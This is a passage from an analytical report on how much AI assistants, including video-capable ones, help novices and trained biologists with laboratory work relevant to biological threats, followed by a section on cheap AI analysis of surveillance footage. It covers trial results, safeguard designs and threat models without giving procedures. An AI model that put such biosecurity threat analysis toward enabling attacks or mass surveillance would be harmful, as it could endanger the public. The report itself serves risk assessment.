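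The trial was so imprecise because the tasks were harder than the researchers had expected. They chose the number of participants assuming that 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it. At the success rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The result is good evidence against a very large benefit from the AI models of mid-2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

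The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants (P = 0.059), but it was significant among the 128 who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. In that group, 80% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 63% of those without. People with AI also succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. Some caution is needed because Hong and colleagues tested only for a benefit and did not correct for testing several tasks. If AI had no effect on any of five independent tasks, at least one would still produce a P value of 0.059 or lower about a quarter of the time.

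The 55% success rate without AI may matter more, because growing cells requires sterile technique and the ability to tell whether the cells look healthy, skills people usually learn from a mentor.

Success was also concentrated among a few people. If success at each task had been independent of the others, about 2% of the AI group and 1% of the internet group would have completed all three. The actual figures were several times higher, partly because participants had to grow cells before they could produce the virus, and probably also because the same capable people did well at everything. Scoring one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning was associated with 1.9 times the odds of growing cells successfully, and having AI with about 1.8 times the odds, so on this task the person's own ability mattered roughly as much as AI.

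### The pooled estimate and the steps along the way

Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined data from all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the results. The model gives each task its own difficulty and each person their own skill level. It also treats the effects of AI on different tasks as related, so evidence from one task can inform the estimate for another.

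The model's estimate of the risk ratio for a typical task of this kind is 1.42, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62 and an 86% probability that AI helps at all. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32, although the raw ratio was 0.79. The estimate is higher because it also draws on results from the tasks on which the AI group did better. This is reasonable if AI helps similarly across tasks, but less so for assembling DNA, on which the AI group did slightly worse for reasons specific to that task.

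The researchers also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group reached each step except the last one in DNA assembly. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step also counts at every earlier one, so an early lead can carry over to later steps. Hong and colleagues therefore modelled how far each person got. Depending on the task, they found an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped people get further.

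Partial progress matters for a threat model because an attacker doesn't have to stop after eight weeks. Some of the people who were further along when the trial ended might have finished with more time, but the trial was too short to tell how many would have stayed stuck at the same late step.

### YouTube and photographs

Both groups most often named YouTube as a helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may convey sterile technique and the appearance of healthy cells better than typed conversation does. The finding supports the idea that beginners need to see the work, but a video assistant would have to improve on the free videos they already had. The comparison may overstate YouTube's usefulness relative to AI, because participants who found AI helpful could divide their answers among models from three companies.

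People who searched YouTube more were somewhat more likely to succeed at growing cells. An increase of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 1.62 times the odds of success in the internet group, but only 1.08 times in the AI group. This pattern would be expected if AI had partly replaced the videos, but the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. More motivated participants may also have searched more and worked harder.

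About 60% of the AI group uploaded images for a model to analyse. The number of images a person uploaded did not predict whether they succeeded at growing cells (odds ratio 0.95 per standard deviation, interval 0.59 to 1.52). Hong and colleagues did not check this for the other tasks. These counts exclude images uploaded to Claude, which accounted for about a quarter of the group's AI use, because the team could not export files from it.

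This is some evidence against a large benefit from photographs, but it doesn't show that they were useless. Someone whose cells keep dying has more reason to send pictures than someone whose cells are thriving, and this would hide a benefit. To measure the effect of photographs, researchers would have to decide at random who could upload them. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, noted in an essay for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that 40% of the group never uploaded an image, and he thought more data would be necessary to know whether doing so helps.

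Live video could also reveal mistakes that a beginner would not think to photograph, but only if the assistant could detect them reliably.

### Wrong advice

The models' written advice on DNA assembly often contained incorrect sequences or recommended the wrong materials. As a result, the AI group asked for materials sooner than the internet group but was no quicker to ask for the right ones. A camera would not have helped, because these mistakes came before anyone started work at the bench.

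*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports on a closer study, by the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND, of the participants' conversations with the models. It finds that the models often gave incorrect advice, and concludes that missing tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. In its leading example, a model from mid-2025 recommended the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong way to join them, while a 2026 model got both right.

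The 2025 trial probably understates how much a text assistant can now help a beginner. Its newest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available only in its last weeks. Nobody has yet shown how much the better advice helps in the lab, since Rodriguez and colleagues compared the models' recommendations, not people's results from following them.

Better text advice could make video more or less valuable. If wrong advice caused most failures, correcting it leaves fewer for video to prevent. But better advice also means that more people will reach the stages where they fail because of poor manual technique, which video could help correct.

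Participants with AI seem to have noticed the models' limits. Between the second and eighth weeks, they became less convinced that AI was helping them, while participants without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### What forecasters expected

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. They included 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions, as well as 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, give these median forecasts for completing the core tasks:

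| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the furthest off, although there were only 17 of them. They overestimated how well beginners do without AI by more than fourfold. Perhaps people who have practised a skill for years forget how hard it was to learn. If so, experts may be poor judges of how strong the skill barrier is.

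Forecasters predicted that 27% of beginners would succeed with AI and 12% without it. The results clearly contradict the 27% figure, but they don't rule out the predicted uplift, because the implied risk ratio of 2.25 is inside the trial's confidence interval.

Sixty-five of the forecasters answered again after learning the result. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A large outbreak meant one with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, and accidents counted. These estimates are very uncertain, since the middle half of the original answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%.

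The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it. They put the outbreak risk in that case at 0.7%, so a fivefold increase in the success rate would only about double the risk. This fits the view that laboratory skill is one barrier among several.

Parry and colleagues report a median forecast of 7% success with AI in 2026 and 11% in 2030 for actual repeats of the trial with newer models. Both figures look low if wrong advice caused many of the failures in 2025, because the advice has already improved.

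### The red button

In the Los Alamos pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues first had volunteers use a version of ChatGPT that accepted video, speech and text, a kind of assistant that the Active Site trial lacked. They expected untrained people to find spoken and visual instructions easier to follow than written ones, but the volunteers generally found the system distracting and used text instead. Some complained that it interrupted them with too many questions. Others disliked its voice or struggled to position the camera to show the bench clearly.

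The system was also unreliable about equipment. It told people to press a red button on machines without one, often enough that the team called this the "red-button" problem. The team dropped the video version and used o1 in text for the published comparison, and the problem then seemed to go away.

OpenAI had suggested that users could show ChatGPT their laboratory setup, and this is the most direct evidence of how that worked for beginners. It counts against the idea, but not heavily. The team changed both the model and how people communicated with it, so the false instructions may have come from a weaker model rather than from video. The volunteers also had little guidance on using the video version, and its interface was less polished than public products. Romero-Severson and colleagues still expect vision and voice to be essential to an assistant for people with little skill.

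In the text-only comparison, three of the five people with ChatGPT completed the three-day task on their first attempt, compared with one of the five with the internet alone. If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

The totals after second attempts are confusing because the written results give three successes in the internet group but describe only two. The table of individual results lists three people in that group who finished the steps, and a laboratory analysis found the intended product for two of them. In the ChatGPT group, four people finished and the analysis found the product for three. The first attempts are a better guide because a specialist advised people before they tried again.

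### Stronger results on a computer

Beginners gain much more from AI when the task is on a computer. In a study for SecureBio and the company Scale AI, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 people worked on eight sets of biology problems, some for up to 13 hours. Participants with AI did better than those without it on seven of the eight sets. On three of the four sets with expert scores, they also beat experts who had no AI.

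The 4.16-fold gain in accuracy that Chan and colleagues cite comes from this study and is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an odds ratio exaggerates the difference if readers mistake it for a ratio of percentages. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of roughly three and a half. This is still a large effect, but people with AI got most answers wrong.

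The exception was a long virology problem, on which the group without AI scored 58% and the group with it 53%. Zhang and colleagues had given all participants the key scientific paper, and they suggest that this removed much of AI's advantage because nobody had to search for the paper. If so, AI adds less when a person already has the right document. The evidence from this one problem is weak, however, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests.

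The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a similarly large effect on planning. Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds (interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible plan for a virology experiment, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. The effect in percentage points depends on the success rate without AI. An odds ratio of 4.7 would raise a 10% success rate to 34%, or a 50% rate to 82%.

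UK AISI also reports that beginners with a language model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. This is weak evidence of uplift on its own, because the report gives no success rates or comparison group. In the Active Site trial, beginners succeeded both with and without AI.

In the UK studies, people who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The Active Site trial found no clear relationship, but its interval was wide enough to include a substantial one. Neither result shows whether more use helps, because people who are making progress have more to ask about and people who are failing may give up on the model.

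The institute's most relevant finding for video comes from testing models on photographs of laboratory problems, such as contamination, with questions like those a beginner would ask. In mid-2025, models gave better answers than experts for the first time. Yet in the Active Site trial, run at about the same time, there was no sign that people who uploaded more images did better. The two findings are compatible because the institute gave the models a suitable photograph and a clear question, whereas a beginner has to realise that a photograph is worth taking.

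### Why the laboratory results are weaker

The table puts the main comparisons on the same scale. The odds ratios for the two laboratory trials follow from their published counts.

| Study | What beginners had to do | Odds ratio with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Complete three laboratory tasks | 0.8 |
| Hong and colleagues | Grow cells | 1.8 |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Complete one laboratory task at the first attempt | 6.0 |
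| Zhang and colleagues | Solve biology problems on a computer | 4.2 |
| UK AISI | Write a feasible plan | 4.7 |

The Los Alamos figure is the largest, but it is also the least reliable because it comes from ten people. Without it, the effects in the laboratory are clearly smaller than those in tasks done on a computer. Better models can't explain the difference, because Zhang and colleagues used much the same generation of models as the Active Site trial.

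The nature of the task explains this better. A model can write the whole answer to a computer problem, and the user only has to pass it on. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often scored higher than beginners who used them, so some participants would have done better to copy the model's answer. At the bench, the user has to carry out the advice. A wrong choice of material can waste days, and a beginner may not know whether the advice or their own handling was at fault. Chan and colleagues also suggest that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

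The deadline and the small number of successes could also explain part of the gap. The Active Site trial could easily have missed a real benefit on its hardest measure, and its results for individual steps look more like those of the computer studies, at least in direction.

A video assistant might help close this gap between advice and execution, but the gap alone doesn't show that it would. Some of the gap came from bad advice, and some probably came from things a camera can't detect.

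### What a trial of video would need

Later trials have not filled the gap. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a small study in which novices wrote plans for a hypothetical virology project. Some used an early version of Reflection's model Beam, and others used Kimi K3, which was already available. The Beam group scored lower, but the difference was not statistically significant and nobody did any laboratory work. Because both groups used AI, the comparison concerns Beam's marginal risk, not the total effect of AI. The company says its laboratory trials are still at an early stage.

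None of these trials compared a live video assistant with the same model in text. The Active Site results can be used to estimate how large such a trial would have to be. Suppose video raised success at growing cells from 69% to about 82%, the same gain that AI produced in 2025. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual standard of significance, researchers would need about 155 people in each group, in total twice as many as took part in the Active Site trial. To detect a doubling of success at all three core tasks, from 5% to 10%, they would need more than 400 in each group.

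Righetti puts the cost of the 2025 trial at $1.9 million but says the shortage of people who can run such studies is a bigger problem. He recommends about two trials a year because AI models change faster than researchers can test them. Four leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running.

Smaller studies could still be useful if they recorded more than final success. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that people vary too much for formal significance tests to make sense in this field, and that researchers should record the mistakes people make at each step. In video trials, researchers would count how often the assistant noticed a mistake, how often the user corrected it in time, and how often a false warning led the user to spoil good work.

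## Uplift for trained biologists

A trained biologist may be stuck on a single laboratory step, while a beginner needs help with almost everything. People use "expert uplift" for three different findings. The first is that experts with AI do better than similar experts without it, which is uplift in the usual sense. The second is that a model working alone outscores experts, which measures the model's knowledge but not its effect on anyone. The third is that beginners with AI match experts without it, as they did on three of four sets of problems in Zhang and colleagues' study. That result does not show how much the experts would have gained from the same model.

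Only a comparison of experts working with and without AI can show whether AI makes them more capable. The published comparisons all concern written work, and none includes video.

### Fifty biologists and GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists who had PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, had GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half had only the internet. Everyone completed five written tasks, one for each broad stage of creating a biological threat. Specialists scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing which ones had involved GPT-4.

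GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, and with about 25 people in each group the trial could have detected only very large effects. People with GPT-4 were no faster than those without it.

The biologists seem to have gained more than three times as much as the students, but the comparison is unfair. Only the biologists had a research version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions, so refusals could explain the students' smaller gain. The students were also more experienced than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25. On two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 did about as well as biologists without it.

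The graders separately scored whether each answer included the tacit details needed to carry out the important steps. This score rose by 0.82 points for the biologists and 0.41 for the students, but again neither increase was statistically significant. A written answer can contain only tacit knowledge that people could write down but usually don't, so the score doesn't measure manual skill. OpenAI also warns that language models write at length, while people searching the internet may not record every detail they find. Part of the gain may therefore reflect fuller notes.

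A year later, *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (Esvelt, 2025) reported a trial that used a question whose answer was not yet public. Shortly before a major report on the subject came out, graduate-trained biologists had to predict what would happen if someone released bacteria built from mirror-image molecules. The ten who used Claude Sonnet 3.5 were not significantly more accurate than those who used web search. The design tests reasoning instead of search skills, but a group of ten is too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Both trials used models that are now far out of date.

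### Better protocols with fatal errors

Trials with newer models show clearer gains. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report released with the model in April 2026, describes a trial in which PhD-level biologists each had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for producing a virus from synthetic DNA. None had a background in weapons or biodefence. Graders scored the protocols out of 96 and checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Mythos Preview ran without its usual safeguards.

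| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than six biologists who had only the internet, with average scores of 0.64 and 0.37, a ratio of about 1.7. In the earlier trial, biologists with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as a comparison group of 11, although they made more critical errors than the Mythos Preview users. The comparison groups may explain the older model's higher ratio, since one unusually strong biologist can noticeably change the average of a group of six. Another difference is that the Opus 4.5 groups could spread their 16 hours over four days instead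 of three.

No protocol was complete, and even the best one written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures. A high mark can therefore make a protocol look closer to working than it is. A biologist might find and correct an error at the bench, so a flawed protocol doesn't guarantee a failed project. But Anthropic stresses that this work is difficult even for specialists with a perfect protocol.

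The model did about as well alone as with a biologist, probably in part because these biologists were working outside their specialisms and could correct few of its mistakes. In this trial, "expert" means someone with a doctorate in biology, not necessarily someone who has done this particular work.

In a separate exercise, ten PhD-level biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Expert graders found no plan that both depended heavily on the model's help and was likely to succeed. Anthropic describes no comparison group, so the results show the quality of the plans but not how much the model improved them.

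### Specialists and generalists with the same model

A trained biologist may struggle with work outside their own field. Anthropic tested this in June 2026 with a harmless task, designing a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists each worked for 16 hours with Claude Mythos 5 and a partner skilled in using language models. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease, two of them world-leading, and the other three were general microbiologists.

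Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge". It may have, but if every team were equally good, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. There were also no teams without AI, so nobody measured how large the specialists' advantage would normally be.

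In September, Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams. This time the specialists did slightly better, although the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs. Specialists still noticed things the model missed, such as a trade-off between several resistance genes. Together, the two results are reasonable evidence that a text assistant can help a trained biologist write plans in a neighbouring field that come close to a specialist's standard.

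The claimed time savings are less certain. In June the graders estimated that teams without AI would have needed an average of 72.5 working days to produce the same plans. No team tried to do the work without AI, so these are guesses by people who saw the finished plans. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a corresponding estimate of only 15 days from the November exercise with Mythos 5.2, but the tasks were different. No report in that series had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The best-rated one came from a team of specialists in phages, the viruses that infect bacteria.

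Anthropic concluded in June that Mythos 5 could not replace most world-class experts but could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams developing new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of its weaknesses. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* objects that such conclusions depend mostly on exercises in which people judge the model's strategy and ideas. The objection has some merit because the groups are small and experts disagree. When three chemists rated the help they got from Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4, two judged it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0.

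### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known evidence that AI outscores experts is the Virology Capabilities Test, a multiple-choice benchmark on troubleshooting specialised laboratory work. Some questions include images, which makes it more relevant to a camera-equipped assistant than a purely written test. Chan and colleagues report that virologists averaged 22.1% on questions within their own areas of expertise, while the best model in the original study scored 43.8%.

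| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own areas | 22.1% |
| Best model in the original study | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 57.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | 58% |

Scores have barely risen since April. The last row comes from an updated version of the test, which Anthropic considers equivalent to the old one. Small differences between models mean little, since Opus 5 scored three percentage points higher than Mythos 5 on the old version and four points lower on the new one.

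The virologists do such work professionally, yet they got fewer than one question in four right. Someone can evidently be competent at the bench and do badly on the test, so a model that does well on it is not necessarily a competent guide to a whole experiment. Chan and colleagues make the same point about benchmarks in general.

The score of 58% also does not measure uplift, because no biologist used the model. A user might gain a great deal from a source that is right more than twice as often as a specialist, or might follow its wrong answers. Comparing how virologists do on the same questions with and without the model would show which happens.

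Models can use some of the visual evidence that experts rely on, but the overall score combines different kinds of questions, so it doesn't show how much the images contributed. Giving models the wrong images roughly halved their scores on LabOPBench, so images can matter, but even there someone had already chosen a relevant image for each question.

A still image can show that a sample looks wrong, but not that someone waited too long or touched a sterile surface two steps earlier. An assistant watching a video has to find the relevant moment among thousands of ordinary ones and decide whether to mention it. High scores on image questions are therefore evidence that a model could help a biologist who photographs a problem, but only weak evidence that it could help by watching the biologist work.

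### Are experts or beginners the greater concern?

Some biosecurity researchers think that trials with beginners study the wrong people. They argue that trained biologists ask better questions, catch more false answers, and start much closer to the goal.

Some evidence supports the part about questions. Anthropic reports that its scientifically trained fellows who tested Mythos 5.1 found they had to draw on their own expertise to get useful information from it. Experts who tested Mythos 5 on chemistry likewise found that it did better scientific work for users who knew more. These are the testers' impressions, since nobody randomly assigned expertise or tested how well a beginner could do with an expert's questions.

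Catching errors may matter more, because it can make the same assistant more useful to a biologist than to a beginner who needs more help. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its mistakes, while others carried the mistakes forward. Suppose a model's advice is right 58% of the time. A beginner who follows all of it acts on 42 wrong answers in every 100. A biologist who recognises half of the wrong answers, without rejecting any good ones, acts on only 21, so 73% of the advice the biologist follows is right, compared with 58% for the beginner.

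Hypothetical numbers can illustrate the advantage of starting close to the goal. Suppose a harmful project has five independent steps, and a trained biologist has a 90% chance of completing each, which gives a 59% chance of finishing the project. Suppose also that untrained people make 1,500 attempts for every one by a biologist, because there are so many more of them.

| Untrained person's chance at each step | Expected successes from 1,500 untrained attempts | Expected successes from one attempt by a biologist |
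|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.015 | 0.59 |
| 20% | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| 30% | 3.6 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 47 | 0.59 |

If untrained people rarely get through any step, the single biologist is more dangerous than the whole untrained group. If untrained people manage about one step in five, the group is as dangerous as the biologist, and above that rate it quickly becomes much more dangerous. Whom to study therefore depends largely on how strong the skill barrier is. Few beginners in the Active Site trial completed all the core tasks, which supports the concern about experts, but about half grew cells without AI.

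The table also shows that experts can be the greater danger before AI arrives and still account for less of the danger it adds. Raising the biologist's chance of success at each step from 90% to 95% would add 0.18 expected successes, while raising the untrained person's chance from 10% to 20% would add 0.47 across the 1,500 attempts.

This distinction matters for the red-team exercises, in which experts deliberately test a model for dangerous abilities. Most experts who worked with Mythos Preview could develop a plan that they thought had only narrow gaps. But Anthropic gives their feasibility scores little weight because experts can devise credible plans without the model. Scores for how much the model helped were much lower. The median expert said that it saved meaningful time, and none thought it as useful as a world-leading expert.

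Another reason to study experts is that they may be able to use each new model's knowledge before beginners can, in which case trials with beginners would give a late warning. This is plausible for written advice. But beginners have more to learn about basic handling, so if video assistants become good at correcting technique, trials with beginners may detect the effect first.

Trained biologists can also learn from colleagues and recordings, so an assistant has less to add. But a biologist with a harmful aim may not dare to ask colleagues about the project itself, only about ordinary technique. They might instead ask an assistant the questions that would alarm a colleague, though safeguards are most likely to block those questions.

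Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes how Fable 5 passed requests in fields such as virology to the less capable Opus 5, which made Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research. The company planned to give vetted biologists fuller access. This is a sensible way to help legitimate researchers while keeping beginners out, but it protects less against insiders. Chan and colleagues warn that insiders can get around identity and authorisation checks, which makes safeguards in the model itself less effective.

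### Would video help a specialist in a new field?

Among trained biologists, those moving into an adjacent field probably have the most to gain from video. Chan and colleagues suggest that such people may use AI to bridge gaps in their knowledge, whereas specialists within a field mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. A biologist who changes fields already has sterile technique and manual skill, but may not know what a healthy sample looks like in the new system or which unwritten habits matter.

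The failed attempts to repeat the 2002 poliovirus experiment offer some support for this, since those scientists lacked, among other things, knowledge of what to look for.

In many such cases, though, a photograph would be enough, because an experienced biologist knows when a result looks suspicious and can usually describe or photograph it. Video would help mainly when the problem is in timing or movement that the biologist hasn't noticed. The assistant would also need examples of good work in that field, and these are scarcest for rare procedures, where a newcomer would most want help.

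Trained biologists might make better use than beginners of an assistant that watches them work. Most of the warnings from Skowronek and colleagues' system were false alarms, but someone with years of practice might quickly dismiss many of these and keep the useful warnings. A tool too unreliable for beginners could therefore already be worth using for professionals.

That advantage shrinks outside a person's own specialism. Anthropic reports that several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least, but one cautioned that people may simply fail to recognise errors in unfamiliar subjects. A specialist working in a new field may recognise a false warning about sterile technique but accept one about how an unfamiliar sample looks.

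### The missing laboratory trial

As of May 2026, nobody had published a controlled laboratory trial of AI help for experienced biologists, and none seems to have appeared since. The effect of AI on laboratory work is therefore least certain for the people with the best chance of carrying out an attack.

OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 devised changes that made a molecular cloning protocol, a method of copying pieces of DNA, 79 times as efficient. This is good evidence that a model can contribute ideas that work in the lab. But the figure compares the new protocol with the old one, not scientists with AI and scientists without it, and a 79-fold gain in one protocol doesn't make a whole project 79 times faster. The gain also came from changing the procedure rather than correcting anyone's technique, so it supports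 concern about AI in general more than about video-understanding assistants.

Chan and colleagues also describe CRISPR-GPT, a system that helps plan gene editing. Junior researchers carried out successful experiments with it, but as with the LabOS glasses, their success doesn't show how they would have done without it.

*How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) is an observational study of ten people, mostly doctoral students, who used Claude Science to analyse their own data rather than complete an assigned laboratory task. All ten already used language models in their work. In future trials, a comparison group with no AI would therefore not reflect how many biologists now work. A trial of video-understanding assistants would avoid this problem by giving the comparison group a text assistant.

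Experts are harder to compare than beginners because their experience varies so much. One solution is a crossover trial, in which each biologist does two similar tasks, one with text help and one with video help, and half of them start with each. Differences between people then matter much less. If each person's scores on the two tasks have a correlation of *r*, the trial needs this fraction of the participants in a trial with separate groups:

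*fraction needed = (1 − r) / 2*

With a correlation of 0.7, a study would need only 15% as many participants, so 45 biologists could give as precise an answer as 300. Chan and colleagues recommend separately measuring planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure, which would help show where any benefit came from.

Technique critique complicates this design because a biologist whom the assistant corrects during the first task may remember the lesson and do better on the second, even with the camera off. That would make video look less useful than it is. Researchers could avoid this by choosing tasks that depend on different skills, but then each biologist's performance on the two tasks would be less correlated, and they would need more biologists.

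## Automated analysis of surveillance footage by states and companies

A police force that wants to know who attended a protest may already have the footage. Any officer could pick out faces, banners and clothes, but the work might take weeks, so often nobody does it. The main obstacle in this threat model is the labour of watching, whereas in biological threat models it is usually skill. An AI model that searches footage does most of the watching, and the user only has to look at the clips it returns.

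A text-only assistant can't examine pictures, so the fair comparison for a video-understanding assistant is with human viewers and the video-analysis software that police and companies already had.

### The labour-cost argument

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil-rights organisation, published *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance* (Stanley, 2019) before today's assistants existed. It observed that recording people had become cheap while analysing the recordings was still expensive. A 2014 industry study implied that the United States had about 40 million surveillance cameras, and nobody ever watched most of the footage they stored. As for live monitoring, experts at the US Justice Department had warned that most people's attention falls well below an acceptable level after 20 minutes in front of a screen. People's movements therefore stayed "practically obscure", a phrase Stanley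 borrowed from the Supreme Court, even when a camera had recorded them.

Stanley forecast that analysis would become as cheap as recording, and that agents of authority would then constantly judge everyone's behaviour in public. The security expert Bruce Schneier agreed about the cause, pointing out in *Computers and Video Surveillance* (2019) that computers can watch all the video without distraction, fatigue or pay.

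The price has since fallen a long way. In *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models*, Stanley (March 2025) put the cost of analysing video with a Gemini model at roughly 10 cents per hour of footage. The table compares this with the cost of a human viewer, assumed to be $20 an hour at normal playback speed. The London figure comes from a year-long trial of police body cameras described in *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026).

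| Footage | Hours | Model | Human viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 1 | $0.10 | $20 |
| One camera for a year | 8,760 | $900 | $175,000 |
| 814 London officers' recordings | 12,212 | $1,200 | $244,000 |
| 40 million cameras for a year | 350 billion | $35 billion | $7 trillion |

At these prices the model is 200 times cheaper than a human viewer. A police force could have a year of London recordings described for less than the cost of two weeks of one viewer's time. The last row is a check on Stanley's forecast, because constant analysis of every American camera would still cost about nine times what the whole US video surveillance market was worth in 2016. Institutions are more likely to analyse footage selectively, for instance after an incident or when simpler software detects movement. If prices fell another tenfold, a large government could afford to analyse every camera constantly.

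The table leaves out the work of checking the results. Mustafa and Husain cite a randomised trial of a tool that drafts police reports from body-camera audio, in which officers took as long to finish their reports with it as without it. Cheap analysis may save little if users check everything carefully. Users who don't much care about mistakes save far more, which is a worrying feature of this threat model.

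The need for human labour has also been a political restraint on surveillance. A government that needs thousands of people to watch its citizens has to trust them, and some may refuse, leak what they see or warn the people they are watching. A government that uses a model to analyse the footage no longer needs most of these watchers.

### What language-based models change

Surveillance combines several tasks, and vision-language models affect some of them much more than others.

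| Task | What older software could do | What language-based models add |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Store footage cheaply | Only a stronger reason to keep it |
| Searching | Find categories that its makers chose, such as a blue suit | Find whatever a user can describe |
| Tracking | Follow number plates between cameras and, less reliably, pedestrians | Look for the same description on many cameras |
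| Identifying | Match faces, number plates or ways of walking | Little beyond clues such as the writing on a jacket |
| Interpreting behaviour | Flag set events, such as loitering or walking the wrong way | Describe events that nobody specified in advance |

Older video-analysis software had to be trained on many labelled examples of each thing it was meant to detect. A vision-language model also learns from text. In Stanley's 2025 example, it might find a zebra without training on pictures of one, because it has learned that a zebra looks like a horse with stripes. A shop or police force can therefore search for something new without paying anyone to build a detector for it.

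*OmniEye* (Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for searching body-camera recordings, developed with the police department in Rochester, New York, for training and review. The system divides recordings into 30-second windows. A model processes the pictures and sound in each window and writes a structured description, which goes into a searchable database. When an officer asks a question, an AI agent searches the descriptions, picks out likely windows and has the model examine them again before citing them as evidence.

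With this design, the model processes the whole recording only once, and each new question then takes little more computation than a text search. It also produces descriptions of people's behaviour before anyone suspects them of anything. However, searches may never find a detail that the first description left out, even though it is plainly visible in the recording.

### Police and commercial deployments

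The best-documented example is Flock Safety, an Atlanta company whose cameras record the number plates and other features of passing cars. In August 2026, Fortune's *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* reported that thousands of law enforcement agencies in 49 states could search and share the company's data. TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered* reports that the network has about 120,000 cameras.

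Flock has added plain-language search in stages. A tool announced in August 2025 finds a few dozen relevant images in a few seconds, according to Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025). Another feature, FreeForm, searches video for people as well as vehicles. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found that police had used it to look for people at least hundreds of times, with searches such as "person on skateboard". Some searches mentioned the person's race or signs of their political affiliation, and some covered many hundreds of cameras at once. Those cameras are still a small part of the network, because free-form search needs a full video camera and Flock is best known for its plate readers.

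FreeForm can also send alerts, which brings it closer to the constant watching that Stanley predicted. 404 Media's *Flock Taught Cops How to Surveil No Kings Protesters* describes police training in which a presenter demonstrated the alerts, using a street gathering of car enthusiasts near Sacramento as an example. A list of things to look for included mismatched wheels and stickers from car clubs. Neither is a crime, and an alert based on them would also flag people who had nothing to do with the gathering.

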